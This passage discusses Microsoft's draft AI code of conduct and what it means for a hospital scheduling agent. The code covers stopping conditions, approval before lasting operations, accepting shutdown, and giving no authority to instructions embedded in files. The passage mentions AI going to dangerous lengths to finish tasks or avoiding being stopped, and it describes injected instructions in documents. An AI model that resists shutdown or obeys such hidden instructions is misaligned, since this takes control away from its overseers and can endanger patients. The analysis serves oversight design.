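Microsoft's draft code of conduct also requires a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) describes this rule as a response to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The code describes the behavior Microsoft wants but doesn't specify how training will produce it, whereas Orseau and Armstrong change how an agent learns so that it has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

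The draft requires an agreed stopping condition for work that a model does on its own. Past that point, the model may not continue or restart until someone renews its authorization. Alongside review dates for people's overrides, the hospital could, for example, let the agent's permission to reschedule jobs lapse every Friday unless the planner renews it. The draft also requires a model to show people any operation with lasting effects before running it, which resembles an approval check.

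Microsoft doesn't yet use the code in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, so it would not apply if the hospital's agent ran on another company's model hosted by Microsoft.

Even a model that followed the code perfectly could leave the technicians with no way to object. According to Gibson, the code requires models to accept shutdown by authorized people. Hennis explains that the deploying organization's policies take priority over users' preferences. If the hospital authorizes only managers to change the schedule, the model should refuse a technician's change.

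The draft also gives no authority by default to the content of files, web pages and other tools, which protects an agent against malicious instructions hidden in a document. But if a technician writes "don't stop pump 3 today, dialysis" in a work order's notes, the agent might treat that as file content too and stop the pump. The hospital therefore has to name the technicians among the people who may override the agent, and give them a way to do it that the agent treats as an instruction.
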